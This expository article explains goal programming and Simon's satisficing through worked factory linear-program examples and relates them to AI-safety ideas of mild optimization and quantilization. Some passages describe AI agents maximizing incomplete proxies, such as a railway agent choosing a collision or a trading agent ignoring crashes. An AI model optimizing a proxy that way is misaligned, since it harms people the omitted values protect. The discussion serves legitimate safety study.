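# Goal programming and satisficing as alternatives to maximization, and how they compare with mild optimization and quantilization in AI safety

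## What maximizing a single metric does and what a target changes

Goal programming and satisficing are ways to make decisions without maximizing a single number. In goal programming, a planner sets a target for each thing that matters and looks for the plan that misses the targets by the least. In satisficing, a decider sets a level that is good enough and accepts an option that reaches it, even if a better one may exist. Both methods came from operations research and the study of organizations. Much later, AI safety researchers proposed similar limits for artificial agents. Mild optimization aims to build an agent that completes a task without searching for extreme ways to score higher on it. In quantilization, an agent picks at random from the top-scoring portion of the actions that a trusted source, such as a person, would be likely to take.

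The older tradition dates from the early 1950s. Operations research, the use of mathematical models to advise decision-makers, came out of military logistics in the Second World War. Herbert Simon (1978), in *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, recalled that its practitioners then borrowed optimization techniques from economics and invented new ones, notably linear programming. Simon (1953) had drafted a model of choice for organisms "of limited computational ability" in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. Charnes and Cooper (1975), in *Goal Programming and Multiple Objective Optimizations*, dated their invention of goal programming to about 1952 and its name to 1961 or 1962.

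The AI safety work came more than half a century later. Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* appeared in October 2011. In a notice titled *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Jessica Taylor's paper on quantilizers. Taylor and three colleagues (2016) listed mild optimization among eight open research problems.

### A factory and its most profitable plan

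An objective function is the quantity that a method tries to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a limit on what a plan can do, and a feasible plan satisfies every constraint. If each unit of a product adds the same amount to the objective and uses the same amount of each resource, no matter how many units are made, the problem is a linear program.

Take a factory that makes A units of one product and B units of another. Each unit of the first earns 40 and takes two hours of labor; each unit of the second earns 30 and takes one. Either kind needs one machine slot. The factory has 100 labor hours and 80 slots, so the linear program is:

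maximize 40A + 30B

subject to 2A + B ≤ 100, A + B ≤ 80, and neither A nor B below zero.

Profit peaks at 2,600, when A = 20 and B = 60. A plan that fills every slot with the second product (A = 0, B = 80) earns 2,400 and leaves 20 labor hours idle. Replacing one unit of the second product with one of the first uses one more hour and adds 10 to profit, so profit rises with each swap until the idle hours run out after 20 swaps. Beyond that point, making another unit of the first product means making two fewer of the second, which lowers profit by 20.

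The best plan is at a corner of the feasible region, where two limits meet, and it uses all 100 hours and all 80 slots. Linear programs in general have a best plan at a corner, although a tie can make every plan along an edge equally good. Because the rate of gain is constant, maximizing continues until it reaches a limit.

### When the number leaves something out

A proxy metric is a measured quantity that stands in for what people want but leaves some of it out. Suppose profit is such a proxy, and each labor hour above 80 does 40 of damage that the profit figure omits, such as exhausted staff or repairs that fall into next year's accounts. The four corners of the feasible region then look like this.

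| Plan | Labor hours | Profit | Omitted damage | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A = 50, B = 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| A = 20, B = 60 | 100 | 2,600 | 800 | 1,800 |
| A = 0, B = 80 | 80 | 2,400 | 0 | 2,400 |

The highest-profit plan is worth 1,800, while the plan that leaves 20 hours idle is worth 2,400, the maximum for any feasible plan. Each of the 20 swaps added 10 to profit but caused 40 in damage.

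Profit accurately measures the worth of every plan that uses 80 hours or fewer. Above 80 hours its error grows, and it is largest at 100 hours, which the profit-maximizing plan uses. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that, in general, the worth lost by choosing the plan with the highest proxy score is at most the best attainable true worth, minus the highest proxy score, plus the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any plan. For the factory, this bound is 2,400 − 2,600 + 800 = 600, which equals the actual loss of 2,400 − 1,800. Overrating is more dangerous than underrating, because a single badly overrated plan can get the highest score, while underrating some plans does little harm if the proxy scores one good plan accurately.

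A high correlation between profit and true worth does not rule this out, since the correlation across the four corner plans is 0.92. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, makes the general point that a positive correlation is limited evidence of association and does not imply that the policy with the highest expected proxy score also has the highest expected value. It adds that stronger optimization does not always reduce performance on the real aim.

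The factory example shows that too. If the damage is 5 per hour instead of 40, the plan with the highest profit is worth 2,500 and remains the best. The break-even damage is 10 per hour, which equals the profit from one swap. Below that level, profit is still an incomplete measure, but maximizing it still selects the best plan.

Maximizing is not always at fault when the damage is uncertain, either. The original example goes wrong because the damage is left out of the sum. Expected utility is the average of the possible outcomes' numerical values, weighted by probability, and the published version of Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists maximizing it among the rules of "classical" rationality. Suppose there is an even chance that the extra hours do their 40 of damage or none. The plan with A = 20 and B = 60 then has an expected worth of 2,200, and a planner who maximizes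 expected worth chooses A = 0 and B = 80 without needing a target. The planner should make that choice whenever the probability of damage exceeds one quarter.

### How often, and how badly

An agent that acts over many steps needs a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the factory's geometry also applies to policies, at least when the numbers of situations and actions are finite. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Its expected reward is the sum of each frequency times the matching reward, so the objective is linear. The achievable frequencies form a many-sided region like the factory's, and its corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Finding the best policy is a linear program, and a change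 in the reward can move the solution from one corner to another.

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. To find out how often it holds, Karwowski and colleagues generated small artificial environments (grids, trees and random networks of states) and drew pairs of reward functions at random. They treated one reward in each pair as the true one and blended it with the other in steps to make proxies increasingly far from it. Then they optimized each proxy increasingly hard and tracked the true reward. It rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, an effect they describe as "common (albeit not universal)". Because the percentage comes from toy problems with random rewards, a designer can infer little from it about the rate in any real system. The experiments do show that the drop can occur without a contrived example,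 although most of the proxies in the study did not produce one.

How much harm maximizing a proxy can do depends on how far the attributes it omits can fall. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with a limited resource and several attributes that people care about, only some of which the proxy includes. In its example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but measure only the first two. As the system optimizes, overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, because the losses in diversity and well-being eventually outweigh further gains in revenue and engagement.

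Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that this must happen under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a closed and bounded set. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. Optimizing an incomplete proxy then eventually takes utility below any chosen level. If the omitted attributes can't fall that far, this result is not guaranteed, and they note that driving those attributes to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal". In the factory, the 100-hour limit provides this protection by capping the damage at 800, whatever the planner tries to maximize.

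*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a bleaker result. In its simplest model, the world has finitely many states, people rate each from 0 to 1, and training guarantees only a limit on the share of states that the agent rates differently. The paper calls a set of ratings catastrophic if optimizing it ever harder drives the expected human rating down to its minimum. If people rate no state as perfect, one wrong rating is enough to make the agent's ratings catastrophic. The paper's example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and give 0 to the fourth, which makes two trains collide. An agent that copies the first three ratings but gives the collision 1.0 will choose the collision, even though it agrees with people about three of the four settings.

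This theorem establishes what a test could miss, but not how likely training is to put its one error on the worst state and make that error as large as possible. A designer needs that probability to decide whether to worry. The model's result is also less severe when people rate many states as perfect. Even so, Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit how hard an agent optimizes, for example with a quantilizer, rather than rely on training alone. That conclusion seems fair for an agent with an enormous number of options and no hard limit on the harm it can do, but it is less compelling for a factory with two products.

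### What a target does to the choice

A planner who distrusts the profit figure can respond in several ways. One is to aim at a level of profit and count anything above it as no better. Another is to stop searching at the first plan that is good enough. A third is to limit how far the new plan departs from behavior that people already trust, such as the way the factory ran last year.

If the profit target is 2,400, the feasible plans that reach it form a triangle with corners at A = 0 and B = 80, A = 20 and B = 60, and A = 30 and B = 40. The true worth of these corner plans is 2,400, 1,800 and 1,600, respectively. The target therefore allows the best plan, which maximizing profit would have passed over, but also allows plans worse than the one maximizing would have picked. The factory's choice among them depends on things the profit target doesn't specify, such as the order in which the planner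 looks at plans or whether there is a second target for labor hours.

### Costly search and distrusted metrics

There are two quite different reasons for giving up the maximum, and chess supplies an example of each.

The first reason is that searching for the best option can take too much computation. A sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows roughly 10^24 legal variations, by Simon's estimate, and no player can examine them all. The goal of winning is clear, but the best move is hard to find. Simon later wrote that people who build decision models can either simplify the world until they can compute an optimum, or keep more of the real world and settle for good enough decisions at "reasonable costs of computation". Computer scientists still give this reason. *On Satisficing in Quantitative Games* (2021) argues that, in games scored by a number, optimizing can take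 more computation than searching for a good enough solution. It presents a method for the easier problem that outperformed the standard optimizing algorithm in both theory and tests.

The other reason is distrust of the metric. Game makers often limit how many moves ahead a chess program can look, even though the computer could easily look further. Taylor and colleagues' explanation is that the real aim, to challenge the human player but not too much, is hard to write down. In a higher-stakes example from MIRI, an agent has to make money on the stock market, but its objective doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

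Unlimited computation would remove only one of the reasons for settling for less than the maximum. Simon's chess player would search to the end and play the best move, but the game maker would need the restriction even more. In the factory, anyone can compare the four corners in a minute, so the omitted damage is the only reason to settle for less than 2,600.

Goal programming addresses distrust of a single metric more than the effort of optimizing. Charnes and Cooper convert a typical goal program into an ordinary linear program, so the planner still solves for an optimum and saves no effort. The objective now measures the distance from several targets instead of a single quantity.

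Stopping a search early can both save effort and protect against a bad metric, so the two reasons for doing it are easy to confuse. Early stopping, which means halting a learning algorithm before it fits its training data as closely as it can, saves computation and also tends to give better results on new data. Taylor and colleagues observed in 2016 that many AI systems were mild optimizers only because they lacked resources and capability, and that designers could rely on this less and less as the systems improved. A rule that stops the search to save effort protects against a bad metric only if the search finds harmless options before harmful ones, and the need to save effort gives no reason to expect that it will.

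## Satisficing: setting an aspiration level and stopping the search

Satisficing is the best-known rule for stopping a search before finding the best option. Herbert Simon described it in 1955, and the word appeared a year later in a follow-up article, according to *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). The broader phrase "bounded rationality", for choice by people with limited knowledge and computing power, dates from 1957, according to Competition Policy International, a journal that reprinted the 1955 article. Simon had in mind people who can't work out which option is best. Whether his rule also helps people who distrust their metric depends on the details of the procedure.

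### Simon's procedure

The decider first simplifies the payoff by sorting outcomes into satisfactory (1) and unsatisfactory (0), instead of placing each one on a long scale. Simon's example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price, so only offers of at least that much are satisfactory. The dividing line is the aspiration level, a term Simon took from psychology.

A seller who would be happy with $16,000 would still prefer $25,000. Simon replied to this objection that the seller may never have both offers at once. Buyers often come one after another, and the seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next. He added that a two-valued payoff can be a fair approximation when money beyond a certain point matters little to the seller.

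The decider then examines options one at a time and takes the first satisfactory one. Under Simon's rule, an option with several possible outcomes is satisfactory only if all of them are. A chess player who follows the rule looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position whatever the opponent does, and rejects a move on finding a reply that prevents this. The player has to recognize won positions but doesn't have to rank them. When Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, he needed to look at fewer than 100 of the roughly 10^24 legal variations.

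In a linear program, the same simplification turns the objective into one more constraint. A factory planner who is content with a profit of 2,000 adds 40A + 30B ≥ 2,000 to the limits on labor hours and machine slots, then looks for any plan that satisfies all of them. Simon pointed out that the usual feasibility tests will find such a plan, and that the planner then has no need to check for a higher profit. Goal programming also writes targets into a linear program, but the planner may miss them at a penalty.

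### More than one need

Many choices involve things that are hard to convert into one another, such as the salary, climate and prestige that come with a job. Under Simon's rule for such cases, the chooser sets an aspiration level for each and accepts an option that meets them all, without having to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. The same rule works for a group whose members want different things, with one level for each member.

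The 1956 article applied this idea to a simple organism that wanders over a mostly bare surface with scattered heaps of food. It sees only a short way ahead but can store enough energy to go some time between meals. Suppose it sees 50 new spots with each move, one spot in 1,000 holds food, and it can last 100 moves without eating. If the food is placed at random, the chance of finding none in that time is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 percent. The organism can therefore take the first food it sees and almost always survive. If it has a second need, such as water, it explores until it sees something that meets either need, and attends first to the more urgent one. It doesn't need a formula that weighs thirst against hunger.

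This works only because food is common enough. If one spot in 10,000 holds food, the chance of finding none rises to 61 percent and the same rule usually ends in starvation. Simon later compared the decider's abilities and the structure of the environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors (Callebaut, 2007, *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*). So we can't judge a satisficing rule without describing where someone will use it.

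In 1964 Simon extended the argument to organizations. He argued that what people call an organization's goal is usually just one of many requirements a decision has to meet, and that the whole set of requirements is better called the goal. On this view, a firm treats a certain level of profit as a minimum requirement. *Administrative behavior, theory of*, an entry in TheorizeIt's online catalogue of theories, describes producers who must reach a critical level of profit but give priority to other goals once they have.

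Simon had encountered the problem behind this argument in the mid-1930s, while studying how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. Officials from the school board and the public works department agreed on the aims of the program but kept fighting over whether to spend money on maintenance or on play supervisors. According to his economics books, they should have divided the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. They couldn't, because nobody could measure those returns. One official saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, the other as a place where children played with adult guidance, and each judged the budget accordingly. Simon said in his Nobel lecture that when people can't connect a goal to their actions, they generally adopt subgoals whose achievement they can observe. Such subgoals are proxy metrics, and setting a satisfactory level for each one does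 not account for the parts of the goal they leave out.

### The factory with a profit target of 2,000

In the factory, every labor hour above 80 causes 40 in damage that the profit figure leaves out. Suppose the planner sets an aspiration level of 2,000 for profit, starts from a plan with A = 20 and B = 30, and adds ten units of B at a time. The table shows the plans along that path, followed by one plan from elsewhere in the feasible region.

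| Plan | Labor hours | Profit | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 20, B = 30 | 70 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| A = 20, B = 40 | 80 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A = 20, B = 50 | 90 | 2,300 | 1,900 |
| A = 20, B = 60 | 100 | 2,600 | 1,800 |
| A = 50, B = 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,200 |

The first plan's profit falls short of 2,000. The second plan reaches 2,000 with exactly 80 hours, so the planner stops there and does no damage. Two more steps would have raised profit by 600 but lowered the plan's true worth by 200.

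If the planner starts at A = 20 and B = 60, perhaps because the factory ran that way last year, the profit of 2,600 is above the aspiration level. The planner therefore accepts the profit-maximizing plan at once, along with its 800 of damage. A planner who looks first at A = 50 and B = 0 does even worse, because that plan also meets the aspiration level but is worth 1,200, which is 600 less than the profit-maximizing plan.

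The three planners use the same target and stopping rule and differ only in the order in which they examine plans. About 79 percent of the region of acceptable plans lies above 80 hours. Plans drawn at random from the whole region would have an average true worth of about 1,890, slightly better than the maximizer's 1,800 and far below the 2,400 available. The problems that satisficing avoids therefore depend on the order of search. Simon offered little guidance on this, remarking that "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". In the house sale, the buyers' arrival times set the order, but a planner with a list of feasible plans needs another way to determine it.

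A second aspiration level removes the problem in this case. If the planner also limits labor to 80 hours, the acceptable plans shrink to a triangle with corners at (A, B) = (0, 66⅔), (0, 80), and (20, 40). Every plan in it is worth at least 2,000, so the starting point no longer matters much. But the planner can add that level only after suspecting that long hours do harm, and Simon's rule, though it allows a second level, includes no way to discover that one is needed.

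### An aspiration level that moves

A fixed aspiration level can be impossible to reach or so easy that nearly every option passes, so Simon let the level change with experience. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find, which narrows the field until few remain. It falls when they are hard to find, which ensures that the decider eventually finds something acceptable.

Someone who finds no acceptable option can also look for new ones before lowering their aspiration level. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one option could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were extremely reluctant to choose only from the options he offered and tried to invent safer ones. He thought people and organizations differ in how much they search and how much they lower their aspirations, and that the more persistent ones search longer before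 lowering them.

The economist Reinhard Selten later extended satisficing to several attributes. As Artinger and colleagues describe it, the decision maker keeps a grid of aspiration levels, one for each attribute, and a ranking of which to change first. After looking at an option, the decision maker lowers a level that the option missed or raises one that it met. When no level can go higher, the decision maker takes the option that meets them all.

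These adjustments help someone who doesn't know what is achievable, but they can undo the benefit of stopping for someone who distrusts the metric. The planner who stopped at a profit of 2,000 after a single step reached that level easily, so next year the level rises to 2,300 and the planner moves on to 90 hours. If that is easy too, the level rises to 2,600 and the factory is running at its maximum profit. Starting too high has a similar effect. A planner who begins at 3,000, searches all the plans without success, and lowers the level by 100 before each new search will first succeed at 2,600, the maximum. Simon acknowledged that in the long run a moving aspiration level might lead to the same choices as optimizing with search costs included. He considered this an advantage of the rule, which it is when the metric is accurate.

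### Simplify the problem or settle for less

Simon had taken the first of his two routes for building decision models, which is to compute an exact optimum for a simplified problem instead of a satisfactory answer to a more realistic one. With Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth, he studied how a company should cope with uncertain and fluctuating demand. The company can keep production and employment steady by paying to hold extra stock, but the best balance over time is usually too hard to compute. They assumed that every cost was quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of a quantity. This made the best rule linear and easy to calculate, using only the average of future sales instead of the full range of possibilities. The rule was optimal for the simplified company, but Simon regarded it as satisfactory at best for the real one, whose costs were only roughly quadratic.

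Both routes therefore settle for less than the real optimum, and Simon thought neither was better in general. The choice matters more when a metric leaves something out. The factory's linear program takes the first route. The planner gets an exact optimum by assuming that every labor hour is alike, and the damage comes from what that assumption hides. The second route allows the planner to include the missing facts, but the planner may still leave them out. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) observed that as the textbook firm acquires the features of a real one (uncertain demand, new products to design, a factory to schedule), the task gradually changes from choosing the right action to calculating very roughly where a good one might lie.

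### What people and firms do

Market statistics can't show whether people satisfice or maximize. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that demand curves slope downward under many decision rules besides maximization, because a price change alters what people can afford. Simon used this result to argue that researchers should observe decisions directly.

Artinger and colleagues review experiments that track how people search. In 2011 Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin paid participants to choose among options whose values they had to work out from a series of positive and negative numbers. They had to show which option they preferred throughout the search, so the researchers could follow it as it happened. Participants switched from worse options to better ones and stopped when they found one above an aspiration level. Another experiment tracked the eye movements of shoppers choosing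 among familiar brands of instant noodles. A model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted their behavior much more closely than a model based on expected utility. After finding a satisfactory packet, the shoppers spent some time checking it before they stopped searching.

Used-car dealers behave much like Simon's house seller. Artinger and Gigerenzer found in 2016 that almost all the online dealers they studied started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. A dealer may therefore advertise two nearly identical cars at different prices because one has been on the lot longer. Dealers in densely populated areas with more competition waited less before each cut, which suggests they adapt the rule to local conditions.

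Taxi drivers appear to use fixed aspiration levels. Their hourly earnings are barely predictable, so they can't easily plan to work longer on good days. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs compared two utility models and four satisficing rules as predictors of when drivers went home. For the vast majority of drivers, a rule that ended the shift after a set number of hours or a set amount of income predicted best.

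Evidence on organizations supports the same conclusion. In 1992 Theresa Lant had teams of managers and business students run competing companies in a training simulation. The teams set their own sales targets, and a satisficing model described those targets better than a model in which the teams made the best possible forecasts. A later study of a financial services company replicated her results with field data. Research on news magazines found that firms based their aspirations mostly on their own past performance, but firms close to bankruptcy looked to their competitors.

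These studies are good evidence that people and firms use aspiration levels. They are weaker evidence that people and firms benefit from doing so, because most of them tested which model best described a decision rather than which rule would have earned the most.

### When satisficing performs well

Whether satisficing works well depends on what the decider knows, and Artinger and colleagues use this to separate two research traditions that have had little contact. One studies decisions under risk, where the decider knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If all the options are known too, satisficing can at best equal the optimum and often falls short. The other tradition studies uncertainty, where nobody can list everything that might happen, and problems such as chess that are fully specified but too large to solve. In these situations nobody can calculate the best choice in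 advance, so researchers compare decision rules on cases that weren't used to tune them.

Simple threshold rules have done well in such contests. Marketing managers often predict that a customer will buy again if the last purchase was within a fixed number of days, and otherwise not. Across 60 datasets from many fields, this rule was the most accurate single strategy for predicting whether an event would recur, ahead of logistic regression and of random forests, a machine-learning method that had far more information. Thomas Åstebro and Samir Elhedhli tested a rule that calls an early-stage business venture promising if it has enough good points and few enough bad ones. The rule was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for a linear model.

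The explanation that Artinger and colleagues favor comes from statistics. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many samples of data, because the model has the wrong form. Variance is the error that comes from fitting the model to one particular sample. A complicated model can have little bias and still predict badly if there is too little data to estimate its many parameters. A rule with one threshold has less to estimate, and its bias can also be small if one attribute dominates. Suppose a linear model scores each of three attributes as +1 or −1 and gives them weights of 5, 2 and 1. The second and third attributes together contribute at most 3, which can't outweigh the first, so a rule that uses only the first attribute will always agree with the model.

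This advantage depends on a shortage of data. Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann found in 63 datasets that simple rules can work well when training data are limited, but that their lead disappears as the sample grows. In addition, some of the most striking results come from rules that do not satisfice. A standard method for dividing money among 25 assets would need about 250 years of stock data to beat an equal split, but an equal split uses no aspiration level and no search, as Artinger and colleagues acknowledge.

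Most of the successful rules in the survey also differ from Simon's original procedure. They use a threshold to classify a customer or a business venture, whereas Simon's decider uses one to stop looking for a better option. Ulrich Witt's 1986 simulation is a closer test. In it, three kinds of pricing rule competed in a market: one maximized expected profit, one used an aspiration level and one learned from past rewards. Which rule survived depended strongly on the starting conditions, and maximizing did not do best overall.

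These findings support satisficing where data are scarce or computation is infeasible. They are much less useful to a planner who distrusts the metric. In the prediction contests, researchers score every rule against a known correct answer, such as whether the customer did return. A factory planner whose profit figure omits damage has no such answer, and a rule that predicts profit more accurately would not reveal the damage.

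### The search-cost objection

Many economists have thought that satisficing requires no new theory. If looking at another option takes time or money, a maximizer will also stop early, once the expected gain from one more look is worth less than the time or money it takes. George Stigler made this the standard treatment in 1961, using the purchase of a second-hand car as his example. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor, who rejects this view, put it bluntly in a passage Callebaut quotes, saying that bounded rationality amounts to satisficing and satisficing is just search with computing costs, so bounded rationality is "just a minor tweak" on optimal search theory.

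The objection has some force, as the appendix to the 1955 article shows. Simon worked out the best acceptance price there for the house seller. Each day's price equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and choosing as well as possible afterward. Suppose the seller has three days, receives one offer a day, and each offer is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller must accept the offer, which averages $15,000. The acceptance price for the second day is therefore $15,000, and a seller who uses it can expect $16,000 on average from that day on. The acceptance price for the first day is therefore $16,000, and the whole plan brings in about $16,667 on average.

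So the optimal rule is itself an aspiration level, one that falls as time runs out. A seller who holds to $15,000 until the last day gets an average of about $16,333, which is 2 percent less than with the optimal rule. The secretary problem has a similar solution. An employer who wants the best of several candidates interviews them in random order and can't call anyone back. The best strategy is to let the first 37 percent go and then hire the next candidate who beats all of them, which Artinger and colleagues count as a satisficing rule.

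Simon replied that to find the best acceptance price, the seller needs "virtually complete information" about the offers that might arrive on every later day. A seller without it will start with a high price, watch the offers that come in and adjust the price. In his Nobel lecture, Simon made the same point against Stigler, arguing that a decision maker would have to estimate the costs and benefits of further search in a situation that was already too complicated to optimize.

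The economist Sidney Winter argued in 1964 that working out how long to search is itself a problem that takes time and information, and so is working out how long to spend on that. In a passage that Callebaut quotes, Winter accepted that one can describe any behavior as maximizing something, but asked how a person with limited resources could have learned the probabilities and identified the right search procedure. The philosopher Jon Elster added that the calculation has to end somewhere in a choice that no calculation supports, and that it may as well end close to the action being chosen. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer noted that each realistic limit the economists place on the decider makes the decider's supposed calculation harder.

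Defenders of optimal search can answer that people don't need to calculate the optimal stopping rule. In experiments covered in the survey by Artinger and colleagues, people who could learn from experience came close to it. This answer works for choices that people repeat many times under stable conditions, but not for the cases that interested Simon and Winter, in which someone faces a problem only once or their surroundings keep changing.

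Both sides of this debate assume that the decider is searching for the right thing. In the factory example, a planner who has reached a profit of 2,000 can add 300 by making ten more units of B. If examining another plan costs less than 300, a planner who weighs search costs will take that step and then another like it, reaching 2,600. Each step does 400 of damage that appears in neither the profit nor the cost of search. A planner who trusts the profit figure would see stopping at 2,000 as a mistake in estimating search costs, but one who suspects that the figure omits something could sensibly stop there even if examining another plan cost nothing.

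## Goal programming: writing down targets and minimizing the shortfalls

Suppose the factory's planner signs a contract for 30 units of product A, but still wants to earn a profit of at least 2,000 and use no more than 80 labor hours. Any two of these aims are compatible, but no plan achieves all three. Thirty units of A take 60 hours, which leaves time for 20 units of B, and the total profit is only 1,800. A planner following Simon would look for new options or lower one of the aspiration levels. Goal programming keeps the levels fixed and finds the plan that misses them by the least.

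It isn't obvious which combination of misses is smallest when one miss is in money, another in hours and another in units of product. Most variants of goal programming are different ways of comparing such misses.

### The executive pay study

Goal programming began as a way to fit a formula to data. In *Optimal Estimation of Executive Compensation by Linear Programming* (1955), Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and the consultant Robert Ferguson developed a pay formula for executives in a division of General Electric. The usual tool is regression, which chooses a formula's coefficients so that its results come close to observed figures. The most common version, least squares, minimizes the sum of the squared errors. But management also needed the formula to conform to the organization's hierarchy and other company policies, as Charnes and Cooper recalled in *Goal programming and constrained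 regression* (1975).

Those requirements ruled out least squares. González-Pachón and Romero (2010), in *Goal Programming*, explain that squared errors with side conditions make a quadratic program, which nobody could solve in the mid-1950s. The three men minimized the sum of the absolute errors instead, because they could convert that problem into a linear program. Charnes and Cooper later traced related work back at least to the Jesuit astronomer Roger Boscovich, who tried to fit lines to astronomical observations around 1750.

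In the pay study, the observed figures play the part of targets and the errors are the misses. The name "goal programming" came six years later, in an appendix to Charnes and Cooper's textbook *Management Models and Industrial Applications of Linear Programming*. There they applied the same device to linear programs that have no feasible plan. Their example, a machine-loading problem, has four conditions on two quantities, x and y, neither of which can be negative:

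3x + 2y ≤ 12

5x ≤ 10

x + y ≥ 8

y − x ≥ 4

The condition 3x + 2y ≤ 12 keeps x + y at 6 or below, so x + y can't reach 8. Charnes and Cooper kept the two upper limits as constraints and turned the other two conditions into goals. Even when no plan can meet every goal, this method finds the one that comes closest to what the planner asked for.

By the time of their 1975 survey, Charnes and Cooper defined a goal program more generally, as one with goals that a plan should meet "as closely as possible". Each goal has a function, called a goal functional, that penalizes deviations from it. A goal can be a single value or a range, and "closely" can refer to a distance or to a ranking in which some goals come before others. They had designed the method to be a "work horse" that was rugged and easy to use without special training. By then, people had used it to plan advertising campaigns and naval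 staffing. In the early 1960s, the engineer James Ignizio had used it to place antennas for the Saturn/Apollo moon mission.

### From absolute values to a linear program

Suppose for now that the planner dislikes either exceeding or falling short of the goal of 80 labor hours. The penalty is |2A + B − 80|. Its graph is V-shaped, so it can't go into a linear objective as it stands.

The solution is to split each miss into two deviation variables, one for falling short and one for going over. If a plan reaches the level f and the target is t, the two variables are:

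n = ½(|f − t| − (f − t)), the amount by which the plan falls short

p = ½(|f − t| + (f − t)), the amount by which it goes over

A plan that uses 86 hours has f − t = 6, which gives p = 6 and n = 0. A plan that uses 74 hours has n = 6 and p = 0. Adding the two definitions, and then subtracting one from the other, gives:

n + p = |f − t|

f + n − p = t

The planner can therefore replace the absolute value in the objective with n + p, which is linear, and add the constraint f + n − p = t. For the hours goal, the planner minimizes n + p subject to 2A + B + n − p = 80, the factory's other limits, and the requirement that no variable is negative.

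The constraint fixes only the difference between n and p. A plan that uses 86 hours therefore satisfies it with p = 6 and n = 0, but also with p = 10 and n = 4, which would mean the plan is both over and under the target. The definitions of n and p exclude the second pair because they always make at least one of the variables zero, but that condition, n × p = 0, is not linear.

Charnes and Cooper showed that the program doesn't need that condition. If n and p are both positive in a solution, subtracting the smaller from both leaves their difference unchanged, so the constraint still holds, but n + p falls by twice the amount subtracted. In the example it falls from 14 to 6. So a solution with two positive deviations for the same goal can't be the minimum. It doesn't matter if the solver passes through such solutions, because the planner uses only the final one.

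The argument also works if the planner gives n and p different weights, or gives one of them no weight. It requires only that lowering both by the same amount reduces the objective.

### One-sided, two-sided and interval goals

González-Pachón and Romero classify goals by which deviations from the target the planner doesn't want. The unwanted deviation is the shortfall n when more is better, as with profit, and the excess p when less is better, as with labor hours. Both are unwanted when the planner wants to hit a value exactly. The objective includes only the unwanted deviations. Any other deviation appears only in the constraint, so it isn't penalized.

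In Charnes and Cooper's machine-loading example, the best plan depends on whether overshooting a goal is penalized. If only shortfalls count, the best plan is x = 0 and y = 6, which misses the goal x + y ≥ 8 by 2 and exceeds the goal y − x ≥ 4 by 2 without penalty. If overshooting counts as well, the best plan is x = 0.8 and y = 4.8. This makes y − x exactly 4 but lowers x + y to 5.6, increasing the shortfall on that goal from 2 to 2.4. González-Pachón and Romero first write the example with absolute values and then with shortfalls alone, as if the two versions were equivalent, but they have different solutions.

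With an interval goal, a planner is equally satisfied with any value in a range. Charnes and Cooper describe one from the U.S. Coast Guard's Marine Environmental Protection program, which had to decide what share of oil transfers between vessels and shore facilities to monitor. The penalty is constant between 20 and 40 percent. Its shape reflects both the managers' preferences and how confident they were in an assumed relationship between monitoring and spills. The penalty inside the range doesn't have to be zero, and the managers could adjust its level and the slopes on either side in light of competing programs.

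Any continuous penalty made of straight pieces can be written as a sum of V-shaped penalties, plus a linear term and a constant. The weight on each V is half the change in slope at that point. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty for monitoring a share x of transfers rises by 1 for each percentage point outside the Coast Guard's range. The slope is then −1 below 20 percent, 0 inside the range and +1 above 40 percent, and the penalty is:

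½|x − 20| + ½|x − 40| − 10

At 30 percent this comes to 5 + 5 − 10 = 0, and at 50 percent, 15 + 5 − 10 = 10. Each absolute value splits into two deviation variables as before, so the problem is still a linear program. The slopes on the two sides can differ. *Explicit Solutions in Convex Goal Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1974) requires the coefficient of the linear term to be no larger in size than the sum of the weights on the Vs, which keeps the penalty from pulling a plan away from its goal.

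In the basic form, every additional unit of a miss adds the same penalty. Extra kinks also let a planner make the penalty steeper from some point on, for example if they think the twentieth extra labor hour does more harm than the first.

### Three conflicting goals in the factory

The factory's three goals, for profit, hours and the contract, become:

40A + 30B + n₁ − p₁ = 2,000

2A + B + n₂ − p₂ = 80

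A + n₃ − p₃ = 30

The original limits of 100 hours and 80 machine slots remain firm. The unwanted deviations are the profit shortfall n₁, the excess hours p₂ and the contract shortfall n₃. The table shows the plans that result from the main ways of comparing these deviations.

| Way of comparing misses | A | B | Profit | Labor hours | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
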